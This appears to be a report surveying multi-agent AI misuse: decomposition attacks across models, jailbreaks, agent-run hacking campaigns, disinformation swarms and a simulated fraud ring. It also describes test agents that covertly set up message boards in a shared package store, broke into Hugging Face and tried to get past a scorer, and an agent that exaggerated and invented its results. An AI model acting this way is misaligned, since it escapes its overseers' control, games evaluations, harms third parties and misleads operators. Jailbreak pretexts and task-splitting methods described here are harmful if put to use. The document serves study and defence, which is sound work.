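Whether agents are colluding also depends on whose interests count. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes agents that shared answers during a web research task, and uses "collude" for any cooperation that gains an advantage on a task in a way the developers did not intend. By Colosseum's measure, these agents might not be colluding, because sharing answers could raise the group's score. An auditor who relies on that score has to make sure it falls when agents cheat.

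## Attacks on several separate models

The agents in the earlier experiments belonged to one system and exchanged messages. An attacker can also combine unconnected models from different companies by carrying text from one to the next. Because the coordination happens outside the models, no developer has a record of the whole exchange.

### Splitting a task between a strong and a weak model

When an orchestrator divides a task inside one system, the specialist models may not recognize its purpose. An attacker who divides the task can also choose which model gets each part. The most capable commercial models refuse harmful requests, while many freely downloadable models comply but do the work badly. Some harmful tasks combine a difficult but harmless part with an easy, harmful one, so the attacker can give the difficult part to a capable commercial model and the harmful part to a freely downloadable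 one.

Researchers argued in 2023 that a single censored model could supply harmless pieces that combine into something harmful. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) extended this idea to a second model and measured the result. In the paper's formal version, the attacker has a set of models and a condition that the final output must meet. At each turn, the attacker looks at everything produced so far, picks a model and writes it a prompt. The attacker wins if an output meets the condition within a fixed number of turns. If the set contains only copies of one model, this is ordinary misuse of a single model, so any extra danger has to come from differences between the models.

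In the main experiment, the attacker wanted programs that did a stated job but contained a particular security flaw. The researchers used 100 programming problems, each with three possible flaws. A strong model from Anthropic's Claude 3 family wrote a sound program without being told about the flaw, and a weak model then edited the program to add the flaw. For comparison, the researchers also asked each model to do the whole task in one prompt, and to do both steps itself. GPT-4 judged whether each program worked and contained the flaw.

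| Weak model | Alone, one prompt | Alone, both steps | With Claude 3 Haiku | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0% | 11% | 10% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2% | 3% | 39% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 17% | 42% | 50% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25% | 16% | 24% | 31% |

Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone, in one step or two. Splitting the task did little by itself, as the column for both steps shows, and it lowered the success rates of the two Mistral models. Using two different models raised the success rate by about 40 percentage points for Llama 2 70B but only six for Mixtral. The weak model also seems to have mattered more than the strong one. Replacing Opus with Haiku, the smallest Claude 3 model, lowered the success rate with Llama 2 70B by less than four points.

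The same method worked with image generators. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 drew a clothed person in an unrealistic setting, and an open model then altered the picture to make the person nude. This succeeded 30% of the time, compared with at most 2% for either model alone.

For tasks with no obvious place to divide them, Jones and colleagues had the weak model invent three harmless tasks related to the harmful one. The strong model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as examples. On 130 hacking tasks, Mixtral's success rate rose from 11% alone to 22% with Opus, a smaller gain than the best in the first experiment. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) similarly goes from a weak model to a strong one and back, and points out that the attacker doesn't have to trick the strong model, because every question it receives is harmless.

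The results for programs depend on GPT-4's judgement and on problems that another language model wrote, while the researchers judged the images themselves. All the models date from 2024 or earlier. Jones and colleagues didn't try hard to jailbreak the strong models, so a good jailbreak might have worked better than combining models on some tasks. The attack would still work against a model that nobody could jailbreak, because the strong model does nothing that its developer trained it to refuse.

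A more recent test checked whether programs ran instead of relying on a judge. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) started with 491 invented hacking tasks that two commercial models both refused. An open model with its refusals removed divided each task into pieces, and a separate service answered each piece once, without seeing the others. For 262 tasks (53%), every piece and the assembled program worked. The other tasks failed because the code didn't work, not because anyone noticed their purpose.

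Spreading the pieces over several strong models could make the attack even more effective. *Magnet* (2026), a study of misuse spread over separate sessions, sent all the pieces of a task to one family of models and found that families differed considerably in which tasks they caught. An attacker could send each piece to the family worst at recognising it. *Magnet* predicts that this attack would succeed more often but did not test it.

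### When several attackers count as one

*Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) defines a mosaic as a conversation that is harmful as a whole even though no single exchange in it is. The paper describes the attack as a game with a fixed number of turns. The attacker sends prompts in pursuit of a goal that the defender doesn't know, and the defender answers or refuses.

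Suppose pieces A, B and C are harmless alone and harmful together, and a student with an innocent purpose needs only C. A defender that sees only the current prompt must provide C with the same probability, p, whoever asks. An attacker who already has A and B succeeds with probability p. The defender can rule out harm only by setting p to zero, which means always refusing the student. Remembering the last few prompts doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can ask for A before those prompts.

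The defender needs a running record, which La Malfa and colleagues call a watchman, of the pieces it has already supplied. Ten relevant pieces have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations, but the record needs only ten bits of memory, one for each piece. Recognising a dangerous combination can be much harder. If the defender knows nothing about which combinations are harmful and can only test them one at a time, each additional piece doubles the number of tests.

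The game has one attacker, but La Malfa and colleagues prove that it also covers a coordinated team. At each turn, every member of the team sends a piece of text, and the proof treats the pieces as one long prompt. A single attacker can imitate the team by choosing each long prompt with the same probability as the team would. The team can imitate a single attacker if all its members see the same random signal, which specifies the whole prompt, and each sends its own part. Both can therefore produce the same conversations with the same probabilities, so a defence that is safe against one is safe against the other. It is also safe against less coordinated teams, because they can use only some of the strategies available to a coordinated team.

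The proof assumes that the attackers share a goal, a history and the random signal. It also assumes one defender, whose view of the prompts is the same in both games and doesn't reveal who sent which piece. So it makes no difference whether one person or five people send the pieces, provided they all go to a defender that treats them as one interaction. The proof doesn't cover five companies that each receive one piece. The student example suggests what would happen there, because a company that receives only C is in the same position as a defender that has forgotten A and B.

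La Malfa and colleagues also trained attackers and defenders against each other, using conversations with a single model. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an untrained attacker succeeded against an untrained defender on 17.0% of new harmful goals. Training only the attacker raised this to 29.0%, and training only the defender lowered it to 7.7%. The trained defender also refused harmless requests more often, 6.7% of the time instead of 1.4% on one of the other test sets. For Google's Gemma 4, refusals on that set rose from 0.1% to 10.6%. Each attack took place in one conversation, so these results don't show how well the training would work if an attacker sent some pieces of the attack to another company's model.

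### Trying many models

An attacker can also send the same whole request to several models and keep whichever answer is useful. Suppose each of five models fails on 10% of harmful requests. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one model fails is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, and the chance that all five fail is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. If all five fail on the same requests because of a shared weakness, both figures are 10%.

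Diversity therefore helps an attacker who needs to fool only one model, such as a user looking for a forbidden answer, but hinders one who must fool all of them, such as someone submitting a false invoice that five models must each approve. A small overlap in the models' failures affects these two attackers very differently. In the middle row of the table, a shared flaw is assumed to make all five models fail on 2% of requests, with independent failures making up the rest of each model's 10% failure rate.

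| Relation between the failures | At least one of five fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 0.001% |
| A fifth of them shared | 36% | 2% |
| Identical | 10% | 10% |

The shared flaw barely inconveniences the first attacker but improves the second attacker's chances about 2,000 times.

Xiang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models*, measured the first attacker's advantage. They attacked four small open language models separately and counted a request as successful if any of the four gave a harmful answer. They did the same with groups of models that also accept images. In the table, GCG and ReMiss are existing jailbreak methods for text, and MLAI is one for images. The last column is calculated from the models' separate success rates.

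| Attack and targets | Single models | Any model in the group | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, four text models | 24% to 46% | 75% | 82% |
| ReMiss, four text models | 39% to 87% | 92% | 98% |
| MLAI, four image models from different families | 39% to 78% | 89% | 98% |
| MLAI, four image models from the LLaVA family | 17% to 75% | 88% | 95% |
| MLAI, two LLaVA models of the same version | 17% and 34% | 39% | 45% |

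Every group did worse than its weakest member, but not as badly as independent failures would predict. Some of the overlap in failures may come from the requests rather than from shared flaws, because a request that is hard to get past one model may be hard to get past any. Under MLAI with four models, belonging to the same family made little difference. The two LLaVA models of the same version added the least to each other's risk, as expected if they shared more weaknesses.

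The group rates may exaggerate the danger somewhat. The attacker gets four attempts against a group but only one against a single model, so part of the gain could come from trying more often. Another language model judged whether each answer was harmful, and its mistakes could also inflate the group rates. If it wrongly flagged 2% of safe answers as harmful, four safe answers would produce at least one false success about 8% of the time.

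Xiang and colleagues then designed a joint attack using four programs that write jailbreaks, one for each target. Each program learned increasingly from the harmful requests it already handled best, so the four came to specialise, whereas in the separate attacks each had learned from every request equally. On the text models, the joint attack raised the group's success rate from 92.3% to 100%. The rate rose from 61.5% to 76.7% with one added safeguard and from 56.1% to 72.8% with another. Two simpler ways of training the programs together, with the same number of extra steps, gained only two to four points over the separate attacks, so the longer training explains little of the improvement. These are small models, and GCG needs access to a model's internal workings, so the figures don't carry over directly to closed commercial models.

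### How many attacks it takes to break every model

The number of different attacks needed matters to an attacker who wants to break many models. Separate success rates for each model don't show whether eight models each need their own attack or one text works on all eight. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates the smallest number of attacks that together break a given share of a group. Its method searches for a text that breaks as many models as possible, sets those models aside and repeats the search on the rest. This may miss a smaller set of texts, so the result is an upper limit on the number needed.

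They used the method to study distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another. They compared two groups of open models before distillation, after distillation from DeepSeek-R1, and after further distillation from Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives the number of attacks needed to break every model in a group, averaged over 100 harmful requests.

| Group | Original | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus as well |
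|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models from five developers | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |
| Five Qwen models and one Llama | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |

Breaking half of the larger group took about 2.0 attacks at first and 1.4 at the end. In a third group, made up of ten small models, training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs meant that breaking 85% of the models took 15% fewer attacks, while their average resistance to attack fell by only 5.3%. An evaluator who tested each model alone would have missed most of the change.

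The averages don't prove that the models acquired the same flaws from their teacher. When the search failed to break the whole group on a request, the researchers scored that request as if each model had needed its own attack. The average can therefore fall because the search broke the whole group on more requests, even if each text works on no more models than before. The models in the smaller group also started without safety training, so their starting figure is hard to interpret. Training the same models on outputs from several unrelated teachers would help show whether the common teacher is responsible. The paper gives the Claude version as 4.5 in some places.

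### What one provider can detect

A provider can refuse a request that is harmful as a whole, and it can stop a decomposition attack if it knows which requests belong together. Attackers prevent this by sending the requests from accounts that the provider cannot connect and combining the answers elsewhere.

Sun and colleagues asked how well an ideal provider could defend against such attackers. This provider keeps every request, knows exactly what each answer would contribute to a harmful task, and knows which accounts it can link, but it doesn't know who will combine the answers. Suppose three accounts it can't link ask for pieces A, B and C. They may belong to three strangers or to one attacker, and the provider's records are identical in both cases. Any rule it applies will therefore treat the strangers and the attacker alike, even if a more capable model reads the records.

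The provider can still block pieces, but it will also turn away some innocent users. The study's main set has 91 tasks that need 365 pieces in total, and blocking one piece of a task is enough to stop it. If ordinary users ask for each piece as often as attackers do, and nothing distinguishes them, stopping all 91 tasks means refusing 91 of every 365 ordinary requests for those pieces, or 25%. A provider willing to refuse only 1% of these requests could stop about 4% of the attacks.

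The provider does better if ordinary users keep using familiar accounts and attackers always use new ones, because it can then treat new accounts with more suspicion. But this advantage disappears if attackers can try again. The attacker learns something from each refusal about what gets through, while the provider never finds out whether the refusal was correct. Sun and colleagues tested ten defences, using 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. They allowed each defence to block at most 1% of these requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. Every defence either exceeded a limit or failed to stop the attacks.

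This result concerns one provider that receives all the pieces. If an attacker splits them among several providers, each has even less evidence of an attack, and one may receive only a single ordinary question.

### What providers would have to share

If providers combined their records, they would be closer to the position of the single defender in La Malfa and colleagues' game, but that defender already knows that all the prompts belong to one interaction. A combined record would contain requests from millions of people, so the providers would face Sun and colleagues' problem on a larger scale. They would also need evidence of which accounts belong to the same person. Sun and colleagues suggest linking identities reliably, making new ones harder to create, or controlling how people use the answers. *Magnet* likewise calls for monitoring that follows the person or organisation behind the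 requests across providers. Stronger identity checks reduce privacy and make the service harder for innocent users to use.

Privacy rules may prevent companies from exchanging the requests themselves. *BinaryShield* (2025) offers a partial solution for services that must keep their records separate, even within one company. It turns a suspicious prompt into a short fingerprint that hides the text but lets another service search its own records for similar prompts. It is designed for prompt injections, where an attacker may reuse nearly the same text against many targets, and it could also help when someone sends one jailbreak to several providers. It seems less suited to decomposition, because the pieces of a task may not resemble one another and each may look much like an innocent request.

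Providers would also need an organisation for sharing what they find. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on hidden flaws and loyalties in AI models, recommends that the US Department of Homeland Security set up a centre where AI developers and data centre operators exchange information about threats. The US government's AI Action Plan already proposes a similar centre, but according to *AI Integrity* it would serve only critical infrastructure sectors that use AI, not the companies that develop the most advanced models.

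Even if providers shared all their records, they could still miss the openly harmful half of the attack that Jones and colleagues described. The attacker can run the weak model on their own computer, so no provider would have a record of that work.

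## Groups of agents directed by human attackers

The attackers in the previous section got something from a model, such as a working program, and used it themselves. Other attackers hand most of the attack to a group of agents, from finding a way in to sorting the stolen data. They set up the group, so they choose its models, its tools and how much it may do without asking.

### What an attacker gains from many agents

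Breaking into a network takes many small jobs, such as listing its machines, testing each one for known flaws and trying passwords. Most attempts fail, so it helps to run several at once. In July 2026, hackers used up to eight agents at a time against Taiwanese government systems, according to the Israeli security company Dream. The technology site Tom's Hardware reports that when one technique failed, the hackers' software had another agent search the internet and develop an alternative. In four days, the agents mapped 21 government systems, broke into at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. The hackers had assembled the software from OpenClaw and Hermes, the two agent frameworks that AgentWorm infected in the laboratory, neither of which is a hacking tool.

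A group also lets each agent specialise. Daniel Kang and colleagues at the University of Illinois tested this in *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2024), which is now mainly of historical interest. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. A planning agent explored a website and then called on specialists, each prepared for one type of flaw. The researchers gave the agents about 15 real flaws without describing them, and the team succeeded up to roughly four times as often as earlier agents.

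Two years later, attackers use the same division of labour on live networks. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems*, a security vendor's report, describes SecFlow, which turns a short objective into tasks for specialist agents. The agents share storage, so later agents start from earlier discoveries and one target can lead to several new tasks.

Stored notes also help attackers continue an attack after a break. In GTG-1002, the espionage campaign that Anderson recounts, Claude kept track of each operation over several days, so the operators could stop and resume without piecing together what had happened. They also appear to have given other teams access to some of the networks they entered.

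Attackers may save the most in human labour. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives two sample timelines from GTG-1002. In the first, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding a flaw and breaking in, and the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing and approving the work. In the second, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours copying and sorting a database, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes. Even with the shortest agent time and the longest review, one person could supervise six such jobs at once, though the real number depends on how many results the operator has to check.

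Agents can reduce the skill an attacker needs, as well as the time. In a later study of people who used AI for cyber operations, Anthropic found that carrying out every stage of an attack no longer requires the highest level of technical expertise. The share of these people whom Anthropic rated as medium or high risk rose from 33% in the first half of the study period to 56% in the second. Anthropic devised the rating itself, and the figures cover AI use in general, not just groups of agents.

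An attacker doesn't always need a group, since a single agent can sustain an attack and adapt to defences. Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* describes Operation Snowball, in which one agent spent more than two weeks attacking a telecommunications company and 13 organisations that used its data centre. The operator sent messages as short as "Go on". When security software blocked one of the agent's tools, the agent wrote a replacement. The clearest advantage of a group is that it can pursue several targets or methods at the same time.

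### Three campaigns compared

Three well-documented campaigns used agents in quite different arrangements. Anthropic detected GTG-1002 in mid-September 2025 and published its report that November. On 4 November 2026, the security company Acronis published its findings on a campaign it calls BOSSAI. Cybernews' *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks* summarises those findings. On 23 October 2026, another security company, TrendAI, described a campaign named after CyberStrikeAI, the open-source tool the attackers used. The tool is meant for penetration testing, in which an organisation has someone attack its systems to find weaknesses. The fullest account of that campaign is Mynavi News' *日本の組織を狙うサイバー攻撃、44のAIエージェントで偵察から情報窃取まで自動化* (2026).

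| | GTG-1002 | BOSSAI | CyberStrikeAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who directed it | A group that Anthropic links to the Chinese state | One person, whom Acronis describes as Taiwanese | Unknown; used simplified Chinese |
| Agents | An orchestrator and sub-agents, all Claude; no total given | 12 | 44 |
| What they did | Everything from exploring networks to sorting stolen data | Wrote code, scanned websites, attacked them | Everything from exploring networks to writing reports |
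| How they coordinated | Software assigned tasks and combined the results | The operator passed work between them | Shared process; links between agents unclear |
| Targets | About 30 organisations | Hundreds, in 11 countries | At least 19, of which 16 or more in Japan |
| Confirmed breaches | A handful | Universities and emergency services | Serious breaches at some targets |
| Main evidence | Anthropic's records of its own model's use | Files on the operator's exposed server | Files on the attackers' servers |

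GTG-1002 had the same star layout as the office assistant, with software around Claude that assigned tasks and recorded progress. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. At the busiest times, it carried out several operations per second, which no human team could match. People still directed the attacks by choosing the targets and deciding when to move from exploring a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen passwords to go further, and which data to take.

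The 12 agents in BOSSAI did not interact, according to Cybernews. Acronis calls the arrangement an "attack mesh", but it was closer to a star, with a human operator at the centre who gave each agent its task. According to Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026), the operator could assign tasks and watch progress through the chat apps WeChat and LINE, and several tools ran without requiring approval.

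A swarm requires agents to share information, so the number of agents does not show whether an attacker has one. Twelve assistants that each report only to one person are separate tools. BOSSAI may have had one indirect link between agents, because reusable instructions carried procedures and details about targets from one campaign to the next. If agents wrote some of those instructions, one agent's output could have affected another through the files, but if the operator wrote them all, only the operator connected the agents.

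The number of models used in an attack can be uncertain. Help Net Security refers to "more than 10 AI models" in BOSSAI, while Acronis counts 12 agents. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* refers to eight open-source models, but Dream counted up to eight agents and could not identify the model behind them, so all eight could have been copies of one model.

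CyberStrikeAI had the most agents but the narrowest confirmed results. TrendAI found no sign of a successful break-in at many of the 19 targeted organisations. The operators used the 44 agents to find flaws, exploit them, keep access, steal data and write up each target in the same format. The platform could also produce fake login pages and forms in Japanese. The uniform reports are good evidence that one automated process handled all the targets, but a fixed chain of programs could produce the same reports, so they aren't evidence that the agents shared discoveries or changed each other's plans.

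BOSSAI did clearer damage. Its agents took case records from Taipei's emergency dispatch system. A patient-care platform run by the city's fire department exposed heart readings, ambulance video and vital signs from 2018. In Thailand, the agents identified 489 targets across 45 universities and took data from three. They also collected about 206,800 residential phone records in Mexico.

TrendAI investigated two other attacks alongside CyberStrikeAI. In one, a person who used a language model only to plan and to write tools stole property records, Windows passwords and email. The attacker got in through a mapping server that still had its original login details. TrendAI concludes that AI has made attacks faster and larger, but that attackers mostly exploit the same weaknesses as before, such as old software and exposed administration pages. Fixing these weaknesses blocks many of the routes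 that either one person or 44 agents would use.

### What refusals achieved

Models are trained to refuse this kind of work, but they do not always do so. The people behind GTG-1002 told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They had split up the attack, so the sub-agents had little reason to doubt this. The hackers in Taiwan also said their attack was an authorised penetration test. These stories work because professional testers ask for the same actions, and a model cannot easily check who has given permission.

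The BOSSAI operator had more trouble because commercial models helped build the infrastructure but refused every request to find or exploit a vulnerability. Open models from Chinese companies refused too, and some replied with lectures on cyber law. To continue the campaign, the operator had to switch to open-weight models on rented hardware. These models were less capable and made many mistakes.

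It is unclear why the commercial models resisted in BOSSAI when Claude had not a year earlier. Developers had improved their safeguards in the meantime, and Anthropic says GTG-1002 led it to strengthen its detection. The BOSSAI operator may also have been less persuasive than a state-backed team. Cybernews does not name the commercial models, so its account does not show whether the same model would have refused both attackers.

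An attacker can keep trying until a model complies. The operator of Operation Snowball used DeepSeek Flash with a jailbreak of about 78,000 characters, which told the model to treat any refusal as a malfunction. Malbear Labs, which discovered the operation, found no refusals in more than 70 session transcripts. SecFlow's settings listed five model profiles, so an operator could presumably switch to another model if one refused.

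### How far to trust the accounts

All three main accounts come from companies with an interest in the subject. Acronis and TrendAI sell protection against attacks. Anthropic's report exposes misuse of its own product, but it also advertises what the product can do and urges security teams to use AI for defence. These interests don't make the reports false, and Anthropic and TrendAI both report that most of the attempted break-ins had no confirmed success.

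The attackers' records can be unreliable because agents misreport their results. In GTG-1002, Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them. It reported obtaining passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries. The operators therefore had to check its claims, as must an investigator who finds an agent's report on an exposed server. The BOSSAI server held more than 90,000 files, including about 9 gigabytes of logs, but some entries may describe actions that failed or never happened. The most useful evidence comes from outside those logs, for example when stolen files match a victim's records. In the Snowball case, Malbear did not say whether it had checked the agent's claims with any victim.

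Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs said that the overseas hackers behind the July attack had combined manual work with AI agents such as OpenClaw, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it was targeted in AI-driven hacking campaign in July*. That supports Dream's central claim but not the word "autonomous" in many headlines. Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep also objected to that description, telling Reuters, "There's still a human in there somewhere." Several other security professionals declined to call the attack fully autonomous, according to SC Media's *Taiwan confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on government systems*.

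Nicholas Butts, who works on AI and security policy at Microsoft, is sceptical about AI's hacking ability as well as its autonomy. In NDTV's *Hackers Used 44 AI Agents To Automate Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, he says that attackers still get in through old and easy weaknesses and use AI to do more once they are inside, and that AI is not yet better at hacking than the best people. His view fits TrendAI's findings, though Microsoft also sells security products. Most organisations have little reason to be reassured, because attackers can find a default password without being as skilled as the best human hackers.

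Early evidence suggests that such tools are spreading. Working with foreign security firms, Japan's computer emergency response centre, JPCERT/CC, found about 1,000 servers that it suspects attackers have used for AI-driven attacks since October 2026 (The Straits Times, *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks*). Most of the servers hosted AI-powered testing platforms such as Artex. The count doesn't show how many attackers used the servers, how many agents each attacker runs or how often they succeed.

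These cases don't show how much working as a group helped the agents. The Illinois team compared its group with earlier agents, but criminals have no reason to run such a test. The campaigns are good evidence that one operator can now use agents to attack many organisations, but only weak evidence that messages between the agents made the attacks more successful.

### How a swarm could fake agreement

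Deceiving the public is a different use of many agents, because the number of voices is part of the deception. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, set out the best-known warning, which the journal *Science* published as a policy forum in January 2026. The article defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five features:

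- the agents have lasting identities and memory;
- they work towards shared goals but vary their tone and content;
- they adjust as they go to people's reactions and to signals from the platform;
- they need little human oversight;
- they can operate on more than one platform.

This definition is much narrower than the general meaning of a swarm. A traditional botnet, a network of automated accounts, may have thousands of members but doesn't meet the definition because its accounts post copies of the same text on a schedule. Platforms often find false accounts by looking for groups that behave too much alike, so agents that write differently, post at different times and remember past conversations would be harder to detect.

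Such a swarm could work by making one opinion look like many. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that officials miscounted a local vote, and assumes that any commenter is right 60% of the time. If five independent commenters all say that officials miscounted, the reader should become 88% confident. But if one operator runs all five accounts and would have posted the same thing whatever the truth, the comments are not evidence and the reader should stay at 50%. The reader's only mistake is assuming that the commenters are independent.

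Schroeder and colleagues describe how a swarm could produce this effect on a larger scale. It could introduce a claim in several unconnected communities, adapt it to the language and loyalties of each, and have other agents like and repeat it. People who belong to more than one community would then see the claim coming from apparently unrelated sources, and some would repeat it in genuine posts of their own. By then, removing the false accounts would not stop people from believing the claim.

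Parts of this mechanism are well supported. The article cites experiments in which conversations with a language model shifted deeply held beliefs. It also cites false claims written by AI that readers rated as more human-like than those written by people, and deepfakes in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. But persuading one person in a laboratory doesn't show that a swarm could change the opinion of a community that also has other sources of information. None of the real operations in the article clearly has all five features of a malicious swarm, and none is evidence that a swarm has changed an election.

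The best-measured older case, Russia's 2016 influence operation on Twitter, gives sceptics some support. One percent of users saw 70% of the material, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues cite this as an example of the limits of human operators, which they argue AI could overcome. A sceptic could reply that the operation had enough posts but too little attention, so making posts easier to produce wouldn't necessarily get them to more people. The case doesn't settle the matter, because agents might find audiences that the Russian operators missed, and because the operation also aimed to spread distrust, which a study of voting and opinions would not fully measure.

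A network of pro-Kremlin websites called Pravda repeats the same articles across hundreds of sites that are awkward to read and get few visitors. Schroeder and colleagues infer that the sites are really aimed at the software that collects training data for language models. If so, the false claims might later reach people through chatbots' answers. The sites' design supports that inference about intent, but it isn't evidence of how much any model changed.

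According to the article, the political harms it describes depend on whether platforms reward coordinated posts, and public suspicion or a return to trusted news outlets could weaken them. It proposes that platforms look for unusual coordination instead of judging whether each post is true, but real protest movements also coordinate in sudden bursts. It also proposes requiring proof that each account belongs to a person. This would make false crowds more expensive to create, but it could endanger dissidents who need anonymity, and attackers can hijack verified accounts.

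### A simulated fraud ring

Fraud is easier to measure than political influence because each attempt has a clear result. In *When AI Agents Collude Online*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025) simulated a social network with 100 ordinary users and ten fraudsters, all of them AI agents. The fraudsters' goal was to get as many users as possible to transfer money. They could recognise one another's posts and choose their own methods, including whether to cooperate. The researchers prepared 2,800 fraudulent posts covering 28 kinds of scam, from false investments to fake charities, and started each main run with 140 of them.

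A fraud could pass through three stages, in which a fraudster attracted a user with a public post, built trust in private messages and then asked for money. Other fraudsters could support the story in public or pose as satisfied customers. The researchers measured the share of private conversations between fraudsters and users that ended in fraud, and the share of all ordinary users who lost money. The table gives both figures for seven of the 16 models they tested as fraudsters.

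| Fraudsters' model | Conversations ending in fraud | Users defrauded |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.2% | 41% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.0% | 17% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, without extended reasoning | 76.5% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45.8% | 11% |
| o4-mini | 44.4% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 11.1% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0% | 4% |

DeepSeek-R1 was no more convincing in private than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it defrauded more than twice as many users. Ren and colleagues attribute the difference to its public activity, where it promoted scams and used accomplices to make them more visible. The two models would have seemed about equally dangerous in a test of private persuasion alone. With Llama 3.1 405B, 4% of users lost money although no private conversation ended in fraud, so either some victims fell for public posts or the scoring missed something.

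The researchers tested cooperation directly by changing only whether the fraudsters could privately share information and coordinate. Fraud increased significantly when they could. This comes close to measuring an interaction effect, and it is better evidence for the value of coordination than any of the three hacking campaigns. Fraud also succeeded more often in longer conversations. DeepSeek-R1's success rate rose from 10.8% after five rounds of interaction to 60.2% after 40, and Claude 4 Sonnet's rose from 10.2% to 76.5%, so a safety test that stops after a few messages would miss most of the danger.

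The models almost never refused. Llama 3.1 405B often chose to do nothing, but of the others, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, and only 0.3% of the time. The results may differ from BOSSAI's because Ren and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier. The task may also matter, since a model has less reason to refuse to write a friendly private message than to break into a server.

These results show that AI fraudsters can cooperate against AI victims. The ordinary users all ran on one model, Qwen-2.5-32B, with assigned ages and personalities, and had no real money to lose. Real people might be more suspicious, or easier to frighten or flatter. Fraudsters also made up one in eleven accounts in the main runs, so the 41% is not a forecast for a real platform.

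Simple warnings did not reliably protect the simulated users. When Ren and colleagues added warnings to private chats, the fraudsters adapted, and those built on DeepSeek-V3 succeeded more often than before. The researchers also tried agents that monitored the network and blocked suspected fraudsters, and they encouraged users to tell others about scams. Shared reports could be especially useful against a coordinated group, because a victim's warning may expose accomplices whose own messages contain nothing suspicious.

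## The Hugging Face attack: agents that organised themselves

People chose the targets in the hacking campaigns described so far, but no person chose Hugging Face. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of tens of thousands of agents that should have had no contact with each other. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an attack without authorisation.

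OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which describes what they found during six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had access to the agents' messages and to transcripts of each agent's actions and written reasoning.

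### A test with unsolvable tasks

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a flag, a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. Any other route counts as failure. Some of the flaws cannot give an attacker access to anything. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to break into as instructed, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks (22%).

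About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. Some agents had enough computing budget to keep working for days.

The unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Some of this difference may be due to working time, since OpenAI also found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the discussion.

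### How the agents found each other

The agents needed to install software but had no direct internet access, so OpenAI gave them a shared store of software packages. The store didn't isolate its users from one another, so an agent could see traces of what others had fetched. Agents could also create folders there, whose names could hold short messages.

On 8 July, the agent that founded the main message board was searching the store for anything that might help with its task when it discovered that it could create folders. Seven hours later, it had concluded that its task was impossible and had noticed that many other agents used the same store. It created a folder with a request for help as its name. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

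Agents found ways to communicate on several occasions. A few hours earlier, other agents had started a separate board, which the founder didn't know about. During training in May, an agent that lacked a file had left a note in the store asking others to upload it, and more agents had then begun leaving notes. On 6 July, OpenAI moved to a fresh copy of the store after heavy agent activity had crashed the old one, which erased all the messages. Two days later, agents were communicating again by a different method.

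An operator can stop a prompt worm by removing its text from everything the agents read. Clearing the store did not work here, probably because the tendency to look for other agents was in the model itself. OpenAI had trained the research model while the earlier boards were in use.

### One false belief

Within hours of the first message, agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. They could have submitted these flags for full marks. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. The agents' largest projects, and eventually the attack, were attempts to get past this check, which, according to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had not included.

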